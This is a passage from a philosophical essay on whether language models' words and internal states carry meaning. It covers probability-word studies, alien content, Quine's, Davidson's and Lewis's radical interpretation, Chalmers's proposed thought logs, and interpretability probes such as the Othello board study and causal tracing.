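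Kejriwal was describing a study that his team first released as a preprint, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), and later published in the journal *npj Complexity*. The team took 17 expressions, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". An earlier survey had asked 123 people what probability each one suggested to them. The team put the expressions into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked a model for the probability, given that statement, that they would launch first, as a number between 0 and 1. Of the 776 prompts, some had short contexts, some had long ones and some were about what "he" or "she" does. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models and ERNIE-4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They set the temperature to 0 to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

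On the short sentences, GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4's differed for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely", by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance", and not at all for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4 was generally further from people than the less capable GPT-3.5, and the Llama models were often further away still. Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80 per cent while a reader takes it to mean about 65, the same size of gap as GPT-4's for that word.

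When the team translated the short sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40, while GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" moved by 65. Translation may explain some of this, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". In the preprint, Tang and colleagues found almost no significant differences between sentences about a man and sentences about a woman, and the GPT models' answers varied less than people's in both. These results give little support to Kejriwal's claim that changing "he" to "she" often made a model's estimates more rigid.

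In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to choose the words itself. One prompt listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked whether the next one "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not" below 99. The team scored the answers on four measures of consistency, and GPT-4 did better than chance on all of them. It got a nearly perfect score on one measure, but only because that measure allowed it to keep choosing the same phrase as the probability rose. Its score dropped steeply on a stricter version. Asking it to reason step by step clearly improved its score on only one of the four measures.

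The main experiment tested how models interpret probability words, but Kejriwal's doctor needs to know how a model uses them. The question also called for the model's own prediction, so the answers may reflect the statement's plausibility as well as the word's meaning. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, avoided the second problem by presenting 11 expressions without statements. They gave each expression ten times to 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

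The models came fairly close to the human scale. They put the expressions in the same order, and they matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, their numbers were generally higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average combines different readings of the word, since some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to fifty.

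Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use probability words the same way they read them. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that answered 50 every time would have been off by about 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. So for the best models, we can reasonably infer how they use a word from how they read it, at least when they are given the probability.

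If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than the reader does, she will underestimate the probability. She may worry too little about a side effect that the model calls unlikely, and be too pessimistic about a recovery that it calls unlikely. She finds a clear and roughly correct meaning in the sentence, but she still ends up with a false belief about the odds, even if the model's own estimate is accurate.

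Someone who denies that models mean anything can still compare the number a reader attaches to "unlikely" with how often the things a model calls "unlikely" happen. Neither study made this comparison, which is what a doctor would most want to know. She could remove the ambiguity by asking the model for a percentage instead of a word, but Petridis and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was often too high.

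### Alien content

When a model outputs the word "likely", the model and the reader at least seem to be using the same scale. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) considers the possibility that an AI system's outputs have *alien contents*, which no human language can express. Suppose that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into an AI system, and it picks out a crucial factor that is present in certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease without a name, but it might also cut across all our categories, so that we would hardly know what to look for.

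The strangeness is obvious in this case, but it would be harder to notice in a system that prints ordinary English. A bank wants its credit-scoring system to classify clients as high-risk or low-risk, in the bank's sense of those words. Cappelen and Dever repeat a point from their book *Making AI Intelligible*: when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it doesn't follow that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Showing that it does requires a theory of what gives the system's outputs their content, and any such theory is controversial. Suppose the system sorts people by some complicated pattern in their records that nearly always goes with failing to repay a loan. Lucie fits the pattern but would repay. The output may mean only that she fits the pattern, but the loan officer reads it in the bank's sense and turns her down.

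Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares categories of this sort to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, everything observed to be green is also grue, so past examples can't show whether a speaker means green or grue. Eklund reserves "truly alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one whose sentences don't contain names and predicates, or one whose nearest equivalents to sentences can't be true or false. "Grue" doesn't qualify because it is still a word for a property. Cappelen and Dever think that even GPT-3's English-looking sentences could have contents that can't be true or false. Lucie's problem can arise without an alien language, from a category like "grue" that matches the bank's for nearly all past clients but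 not for her.

Translation will not reveal such a category if no human word matches it. Cappelen and Dever describe two alternatives, bridging and integration. Bridging means finding a human concept that is similar to the system's or overlaps with it. Integration means adding a word for the system's category to our own language. If the system flashes a red light whenever it detects something in its category, an easy way to do this is to stipulate that "gloobish" describes anything that sets off the light. Similarly, a bank could tell Lucie that "high risk" means whatever makes the system print "high risk", but she would understand no more than before. A more useful word would stand for the feature itself. But people normally acquire words like that by deferring to other speakers, and Cappelen and Dever are not sure that anyone can defer to a machine in the required way.

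To discover that "high risk" had an alien content, a user would need to see the system's verdicts on many people, including unusual cases in which the candidate meanings would lead to different verdicts. She would also need to know how the system was trained. If its developers trained it on records of which clients had failed to repay, that is some reason to take "high risk" in the bank's sense. If they trained it on records of which applicants the bank's staff had turned down, "resembles people we have refused" would be a better reading. Lucie sees only one sentence about herself. The bank might be able to get the rest of this information if the company that built the system will share it.

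Cappelen and Dever accept that not every hidden pattern is a content. They imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. Anyone who attributes alien content has to explain why the facts they point to could give rise to content at all. A more ordinary explanation of Lucie's case is that the sentence has its usual English meaning and the system has made a mistake about her. If the output is a false statement about risk, she can ask the bank to correct it. If it is a true statement about something else, the bank has been relying on information about something other than risk. Both explanations fit the same verdicts. More verdicts would show where the system sorts people differently from the bank, but not which explanation is right. That depends on whether the conventions of English or the system's training determine what its words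 mean.

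## Working out what a system believes, wants and means

The bank in Lucie's case can't decide what "Lucie is high risk" means without also deciding what the system takes to be true. Philosophers studied this problem in people long before it arose in software, asking how someone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means without already knowing any of the three. Donald Davidson named this task *radical interpretation*, and Chalmers has proposed a version of it for AI systems.

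### Gavagai

Davidson was developing an idea of W. V. O. Quine's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A translator meets a man whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, he says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, she works out which of his words mean yes and no, then asks "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and again when only an owl is.

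Even if every test succeeds, she still doesn't know whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or brief stages in a rabbit's life. All three are present whenever a rabbit is, and anyone who points at one also points at the others. She could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes wouldn't prove that the word refers to whole rabbits, because the expression she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case, a man who was talking about rabbit parts would also say yes.

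Quine thought that the physical facts settle whatever there is to settle, and that the ones relevant to language are facts about how people are disposed to speak. His thesis of *indeterminacy* is that if several translations fit all those facts, none is uniquely correct, so more evidence would not help the translator choose. Noam Chomsky objected that in every science the evidence fits more than one theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because two translators could agree on a complete theory of nature and still attribute different beliefs to the same speaker, with nothing in the theory to show which was right.

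The reply depends on Quine's view that only behaviour counts. Someone who thinks that events in a speaker's brain help determine what he means can say that a complete theory of nature would include the facts that settle his meaning, and that Quine ignored them. This matters for language models because researchers can examine a model's internals in far more detail than anyone can examine a brain.

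### Solving for three unknowns

Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out the conditions under which a stranger's sentences are true. He allowed the interpreter to know which sentences the speaker holds true, for example that she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. She holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so anyone who knew one of these could infer the other. But the interpreter starts with neither. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the evidence can't include detailed information about her beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out both what she believes and what her sentences mean at the same time.

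Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, quote Davidson's solution, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". The method relies on the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that her beliefs are broadly like his own. If it is raining and she says "Es regnet", he assumes she believes that it is raining and provisionally infers that the sentence means "It is raining". He then checks whether this reading of "regnet" makes sense in her other sentences. He can still attribute false beliefs to her. If she says "Es regnet" while a garden sprinkler is spraying her window, it makes more sense to conclude that she mistakenly believes it is raining than to give the word a new meaning.

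Desires add a third unknown. Suppose a chess program moves its queen to f8 and prints "This wins". The obvious interpretation is that it wants to win and believes the move will win. But one could also say that it wants to lose, believes the move will lose, and uses "wins" to mean *loses*. This fits the move and the printed words equally well, because the three reversals compensate for one another. Reversing only one of them wouldn't work, since a program that wanted to lose and thought the move would win would have no reason to make it. So an interpreter has to work out the goal, beliefs and meanings together. Charity counts against the reversed interpretation, because it makes the program wrong about the result of every game that the program wins or loses.

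Davidson meant his account to cover ordinary conversation too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of people in line at the supermarket. We seldom notice that we are interpreting them, because we start by assuming they use words as we do.

### Karl

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives the problem its most general form. Suppose we want to know a man called Karl as a person, but we know only the physical facts about him. We know all of these, including the charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history and what he would have done in other circumstances. Lewis asks us to "solve for the rest", which consists of Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the conditions under which his sentences are true. We might discover that Karl accepts the sentence "ownsnay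 isyay itewhay" before we know whether he believes that snow is white.

Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask which facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, rather than to describe a practical method. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. This leads to interpretationism, the view Lederman and Mahowald appealed to. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, a correct interpretation determines what a subject's mental states are. On this view, if the best interpretation of a system includes a belief, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has it.

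A correct interpretation has to satisfy six principles, as well as it can:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires roughly what we would if we had had his evidence and training, including any mistakes we would have made.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: his attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless one is, and he expects the same of others.
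- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we describe them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of the principle of charity suggests that a language model will share the errors common in its training text, since that text is most of its evidence. The principle of truthfulness is harder to apply, because a model also writes stories, jokes and arguments for positions it was told to defend.

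Lewis also thought that Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, and only then the meanings of his sentences. A chatbot that only prints text gives an interpreter very little to start from. An AI agent that edits files, books trains or plays chess gives more, because an observer can describe the results of its actions without first interpreting its words.

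In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) argues that we should interpret Karl's kind, not Karl alone, a correction that also matters for models. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. Even if a defect in one calculator changes what that state does, the state still amounts to having that number there, because it does so in 58Cs generally. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind to use, and that different choices can lead to different interpretations. For a language model, the kind could include only copies with the same weights, or also versions with different post-training.

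### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers replaces the physical facts about Karl with computational facts about an AI system. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The aim is to derive the system's propositional attitudes from these facts and relevant facts about its environment. The task is less hypothetical for AI because developers can know almost everything about a model's computation, while nobody will ever have complete physical knowledge of a person.

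The product would be a *thought log*. Chalmers gives a very simple one for a system that is playing chess. In substance, it reads:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system wins this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | If it moves its queen to f8, it will win |
| Goal | It moves its queen to f8 |
| Action | It moves its queen to f8 |

*Credence* is degree of belief, so the system gives the move an 80 per cent chance of winning. The log both records and explains the move. Lewis hoped to state the rationalization principle in terms of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, moving the queen has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The move is rational if no other move has a higher expected utility.

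A list of active concepts would not explain the move. It might contain *queen*, *f8* and *win*, but the same concepts would be active if the system had judged that the move would not win, as with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The system's attitude also matters. Chalmers imagines one AI system that believes that members of some group are often denied loans and another that has this as a goal, a difference that would matter to a bank buying one of them.

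A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many others. If it believes that a bat is a mammal, it arguably also believes that a bat is a mammal or a teapot, and so on. Chalmers therefore distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. A log could be limited to the occurrent attitudes, or to the most important ones.

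Researchers are still far from producing such a log. Probes, causal tracing and sparse autoencoders recover some of what it would need, and chains of thought are already written in sentences, but Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Even if researchers knew the whole computation, they would still need a theory of which computational facts give a state its content, and no complete theory exists.

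A log could still help show what a model means by "A bat is stuck in the window". If the log recorded a judgement that a flying mammal was stuck there, and this judgement led to the printed words, the model would come close to having what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention to communicate that the animal is stuck. To show speaker meaning in Grice's sense, the log would also need to record a communicative intention. If someone had asked for an example of an ambiguous sentence, the log might contain neither the judgement nor the intention, only the goal of providing an example.

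### Three cities

The most general objection to thought logs is that a system may not have a single correct one. A small language with names for only three cities illustrates the argument. Suppose we arrange Rome, Paris and Cairo in a circle, in that order, and reinterpret each name as referring to the next city. "Rome" then refers to Paris, "Paris" to Cairo and "Cairo" to Rome. We also adjust the predicates to match, so that "is in Italy" applies to a city if the one before it is in Italy.

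| Sentence | What the shifted interpretation takes it to say | Truth value on both interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | The city before Paris is in Italy | True |
| Paris is in Italy | The city before Cairo is in Italy | False |
| Cairo is in Africa | The city before Rome is in Africa | True |
| Paris is north of Rome | The city before Cairo is north of the city before Paris | True |

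This works for any language of this kind. Let s be the shift from each city to the next. On the ordinary interpretation, a name refers to a city c and a predicate applies to the cities in a set E. On the shifted interpretation, the name refers to s(c) and the predicate applies to s(E), the cities that come right after those in E. The shift never sends two cities to the same city, so s(c) is in s(E) exactly when c is in E, and every simple sentence keeps its truth value. So do sentences built with "not", "and" or "some city", because the shift doesn't leave any city out. Davidson's own version takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome and adjusts "is a city in Italy" accordingly.

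*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues from indeterminacy against thought logs, which are meant to record a system's beliefs and goals. According to interpretationism, a system's attitudes are whatever best rationalises its behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well, in which case there would be no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to record. The log would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, and would be at most a useful way of describing the system. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

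The three-city example doesn't establish that much. Because the circle is fixed, the ordinary and shifted readings of a sentence would have the same truth value in every possible situation. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On their view, "Rome is in Italy" expresses the same proposition on both readings, so the log would not change. If propositions are instead made of concepts, the log would change, since one log would be about Rome and the other about Paris.

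Lewis accepted this mild indeterminacy about the parts of sentences. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, an interpreter may have to compromise, and several compromises may be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants, or about when his sentences are true. If someone proved that his principles allowed this, he would conclude that a principle was missing. Lewis called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument, but the three cities are not a counterexample to it.

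In a closer example from Davidson, someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means *green* and is right about emeralds, or that she means *blue* and is wrong about them. The two interpretations give her sentence different truth values, and Davidson thought that no fact makes one interpretation correct rather than the other. Lucie's case has the same structure, since one log would contain a false judgement that she is high risk and the other a true judgement that she fits a pattern.

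### Can anything rule out the rival interpretations?

One way to rule out the shifted interpretation is to require a causal connection between a word and what it refers to, as Cappelen and Dever do. Rome, not Paris, is the main source of the information a model has under the name "Rome". Hilary Putnam argued that adding constraints can't help, because a constraint is only more theory, and its words can be reinterpreted too. If "Rome" can refer to Paris, then "causes" can stand for some other relation. But the proposal is that causation itself connects words with things, whatever the word "causation" refers to. Putnam's argument shows that we can't secure reference just by adding sentences to our theory, but it leaves open whether causes play a part.

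A causal constraint doesn't help with "gavagai", because a rabbit and its undetached parts are present together and reflect the same light. Lewis's later answer to Putnam is more useful. Among interpretations that otherwise do equally well, he prefers the one that assigns the most *natural* properties, those that mark real similarities between things. Green things, for example, resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached part of one, and being in Italy is more natural than coming after a city in Italy on an arbitrary list.

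However, the perfectly natural properties are supposed to be the ones that physics discovers, and few ordinary words stand for anything very natural by that standard. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that these properties do too little to determine what we mean. Its example, from Chomsky, is that we call the sea water but don't call tea water, even though the sea contains far more besides H₂O than a cup of tea does. The difference seems to depend on what people care about. The preference for natural properties could also mislead someone interpreting an AI system, who might treat her own familiar categories as the natural ones and so overlook the kind of unfamiliar category that Cappelen and Dever warn about.

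The conference abstract raises the worry that if meaning depends on interests, it might also depend on who is interpreting. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* replies with Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could speak. If this is because lions care about different things, a correct interpretation would have to reflect the lion's interests, not the interpreter's. So the role of interests doesn't by itself make a log relative to whoever writes it. It does create a problem for language models, since it is unclear what interests they have, if any.

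Davidson didn't think indeterminacy threatened the reality of meaning. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. One thermometer reads 20 and another 68, but they agree if the first is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit. We only have to choose a scale and keep to it. In the same way, anyone who knows the order of the three cities can convert a log from one interpretation to the other.

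The comparison is less reassuring when one log lists a desire to protect people and another lists a desire to harm them. It then matters whether both logs fit all the facts, including what the system would do in every possible situation. If they do, they predict the same actions, and a safety researcher can use either. If they fit only what the system has done so far, they may predict different actions in future. This is the ordinary uncertainty that Chomsky described, and more tests can reduce it. Researchers will always have limited evidence, so they are much more likely to face this uncertainty than indeterminacy.

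Lewis also suggests that if several interpretations remain tied for best, we can attribute to Karl only the attitudes on which they agree. (He mentions the more daring option of attributing all of them.) A thought log could follow the same rule. For Lucie, it might record that the system had put her in the same class as certain earlier clients, and leave open whether this was a judgement about risk. Such a log would contain less than Chalmers hopes for, but it would not depend on an arbitrary choice between interpretations.

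### Minds, surroundings and lookup tables

Chalmers argues that we can log an AI system's attitudes even if it has no mind, because the log can use a broader notion of attitude on which even a thermostat has a goal. Attitudes in this broader sense can help explain and predict what a system does. He distinguishes this project from *mentalistic* interpretability, which would use evidence from inside a system to help determine whether it has genuine beliefs and desires. He thinks some of the dispute about genuine belief is verbal, because the word "belief" covers several notions.

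The broader notion of attitudes makes logs easier to defend but limits what they can show about meaning. A thermostat's goal of 70 degrees is not an intention to communicate. If a log shows only that a model has attitudes in this broad sense, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept every entry and still deny that the model's words have meaning. To answer them, a log would have to show the particular kind of attitudes they think meaning requires.

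A model may also give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Chalmers notes that people give wrong answers too, and that a stable wrong answer is a sign of a false belief. He suggests treating cases where the answer changes with the wording like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither definitely believes something nor definitely doesn't. The log could then record a different judgement on each occasion without attributing a lasting belief.

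Externalism raises a different difficulty, since examining a system can't reveal content that depends on the world outside it. Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of a city called "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. The city is London, so we say Pierre believes that London is pretty. If the city he had heard of had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, although nothing in his head would have been different. Lewis wanted his interpretation of Karl to include only what is in the head, which philosophers call *narrow content*.

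Chalmers allows a log to record narrow content, to add facts about the environment, or to do some of each. A log of narrow content could use "the clear liquid around here" where we would say "water". Narrow content is often enough to predict what a system will do, but not always what the result will be. If a log records that an agent intends to delete the file called "report", its user also needs to know which folder the agent is working in to know which file would be deleted. Narrow content also doesn't determine whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, since that depends on the name's history.

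A log can also leave out important differences in how systems work inside. Suppose one chess program calculates that moving the queen to f8 will win, while another looks up the position in a stored table that marks the move as winning. Both have the goal of winning, make the same judgement and move the queen, so both could get the same log. But correcting one entry in the table would change the second program's play in a single position, while correcting a mistake in the first program's method of calculation could change its play in thousands. Similarly, one network might store the fact that a bat is a mammal or a bird, while another stores only that a bat is a mammal and works out the longer claim when asked.

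Chalmers proposes two additions that would help. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, so only the program that calculates would have a chain of judgements about possible replies. *Mechanism logging* would also record which internal processes produced each attitude. He accepts that explanations in terms of algorithms often predict better than those in terms of beliefs and goals, but he argues that people can understand beliefs and goals, and that these give the system's reasons for acting. For the program with the table, the full explanation might simply be that it looked up the move.

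## When does an internal state of a model stand for something?

A thought log can record a judgement about a bat only if something inside the system stands for a bat. Good answers alone don't prove that anything does. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for seven times two, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times, but he was picking up unintended cues from his handler and the crowd, so nothing in his head had to stand for fourteen. When a child answers correctly, we can fairly assume that the child is thinking somewhat as we do, because we know that children's brains resemble adults'. Grzankowski points out that we have no such background knowledge about language models, and concludes that researchers need to look inside them.

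### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations at a given place in a network represent a property of the text if:

- they carry information about the property;
- the model uses that information to do its task;
- they can be wrong about the property.

Millière and Buckner also ask for information, use and the possibility of error, but they list only the first two as conditions. They treat error as something a theory of representation has to explain.

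An internal state needs to do more than carry information to stand for something. Every effect carries some information about its cause, and an activation may carry plenty that the model never uses. If carrying information were enough, error would also be hard to explain. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a strict definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given the state, is 1, and notes that on this definition a state can't carry false information.

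A looser definition in terms of causes has a similar problem. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need a reason to think the state is *supposed* to respond to flies. The usual reason is its function. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. In the same way, evolution or learning can preserve an internal state because it tracked a certain thing, and the state is then in error when something else sets it off.

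*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the conditions on information and use but drops the one on error. It argues that a state can be inaccurate most of the time and still lead to reliable success. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator will usually be wrong, but may live longer as a result. So a researcher can't assume that accurate states explain a model's successes and inaccurate ones its failures. But the animal's alarms are still false when there is no predator. The condition on error is hard to give up in an account of meaning, because the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" can be false, and a state that could never be wrong would not help to explain how that is possible.

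### Singular or plural

Both accounts illustrate the conditions with grammar. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb must agree with "man", although "children" is nearer. Suppose a researcher thinks the activations at some layer represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

She begins with information. She runs the model on many sentences whose subjects she has already classified, records the activations, and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the activations alone. Then she tests it on new sentences. Harding connects the probe's success to a standard measure of information. If Z is the number of the subject and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

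I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, can't be smaller than H(Z | h). So if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A failed probe proves much less, since a better one might have succeeded.

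Next the researcher tests whether the model uses the information, by altering the activation so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural. If the model had been giving "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, and it now gives each about 50, it was relying on the information she removed. If it switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its prediction may have got worse, but she has damaged something to do with tense rather than number. Harding therefore requires the output to get worse in a way that fits the property. The researcher should also check that probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence, still give the same readings, because a single activation carries information about many things at once. Nobody can check every other property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study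 in which erasing information about number directly impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree.

To test for error, a researcher needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model continues "The man with the children" with "wave" instead of "waves". If the probe's output for the activation is "plural", she shifts the activation until the output is "singular", changing as little else as possible. If the model now produces "waves", a mistaken state probably caused the error. If the probe's output was already "singular" before the change, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in a later layer.

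Millière and Buckner add that this last step relies on a standard of correctness that the experiment can't supply. The intervention shows that the state led to the wrong verb, but calling the state itself incorrect assumes that its function is to track the number of the subject. This assumption is safe for grammar, since training adjusted the network whenever it predicted the wrong verb. It may be less safe for a state that is supposed to stand for bats, because bats, unlike the number of a subject, are not a property of the text.

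### What training selects for

In pretraining, a prediction is right if it matches the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. If a story says the moon is made of cheese, "cheese" is the right prediction. So pretraining seems to give a model's states only the function of tracking text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin raised this objection in 2021, and it is a problem for any attempt to show that a state correlated with the word "bat" stands for bats.

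In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière offer an answer in two parts, one about causal connection and one about function. They think the causal part is fairly easy. A text-only model has no direct contact with bats, but most people have had no contact with enriched uranium and can still think about it, because information has reached them through others. They find the part about function harder. They accept that the immediate function of a language model is to predict tokens, and ask whether its states also acquire further functions that predicting tokens serves.

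They argue that post-training can supply these. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and less falsehood. Training then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. An internal state that helps the model say true things about bats will survive this process, and one that doesn't distinguish the animal from the sports equipment will tend not to. The first state survives because it fits the facts about bats. On the theory of function that applies to hearts, fitting those facts is therefore its function. The state can have formed in pretraining, as long as post-training is part of the reason the model still has it.

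But judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all thought that bats were blind, training would favour the answer that bats are blind. One could then say that the state's function is to track the judges' opinions, which is the same problem as the frog's. Mollo and Millière can reply that the judges' opinions about bats are mostly right because of what bats are like, and that a child who learns from teachers is in the same position. This reply seems fair where the judges know the subject or look things up, but it is weaker where they reward an answer for being pleasant or confident. The argument works best when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests.

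Cameras and bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A state caused by a photograph of a bat stands for bats only if it has the function of tracking them, and a state caused only by text could have that function too. Mollo and Millière also think that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough, in limited domains where a system can't predict the text well without tracking what the text is about.

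### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opposing discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and the lists did not record which discs each move flipped. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The team then trained probes to read from the network's internal state whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. The probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on an untrained network of the same design.

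They also altered the activations until the probe's reading of one square flipped. Millière and Buckner report that the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the activations carried information about the board, and the network used it. Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that very simple probes could read the board if they classified pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". The network's categories were slightly different from the ones the first researchers had in mind.

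Millière and Buckner also describe follow-up studies in which the network seems to work out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together give a reliable answer, rather than with one consistent procedure. There is also no evidence that it tries out future moves on its internal board. Whether it has a "model" of the game depends on how much coherence the word requires. But a state can stand for a white disc on E3 even if many rough rules produce it, just as a person can tell from a mixture of cues who is winning an argument.

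The Othello example gives Mollo and Millière only limited support. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a network can't track one without tracking the other. Ordinary text doesn't determine the facts it describes. Someone can write "A bat is stuck in the window" when there is no bat, and a model would predict the rest of the story equally well.

An older study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), falls somewhere in between. It looked in the activations for the situation that a text describes. For example, after a short passage about a chest and a key, a probe was used to recover the facts that the chest was empty and that the key was not in it. The study treats a text as narrowing down the possible situations, so that each proposition is true, false or still open. The probes had considerable success, and editing the activations changed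 what the models went on to write. These states concern more than the words, since a text can imply that a chest is empty without saying so, but they would be the same whether the chest was real or invented.

### Facts, features and languages

Probes find only what researchers have thought of looking for. A method called *causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the output instead. Applied to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it involves three runs of the model:

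1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally, and the researchers save every activation and the probability of "Paris".
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely.
3. They keep the noise but put back one saved activation, and see how far the probability recovers. They repeat this for each token and layer.

The team did this for about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by about 19 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, recovered about 9 of those points. The team also edited the weights in a middle layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome, and it then answered related questions accordingly. This is good evidence that the model uses something stored at "Tower"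 to produce "Paris", but weaker evidence about what the stored information stands for, because the method restores the whole activation at once.

*Sparse autoencoders* are a way of taking an activation apart. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

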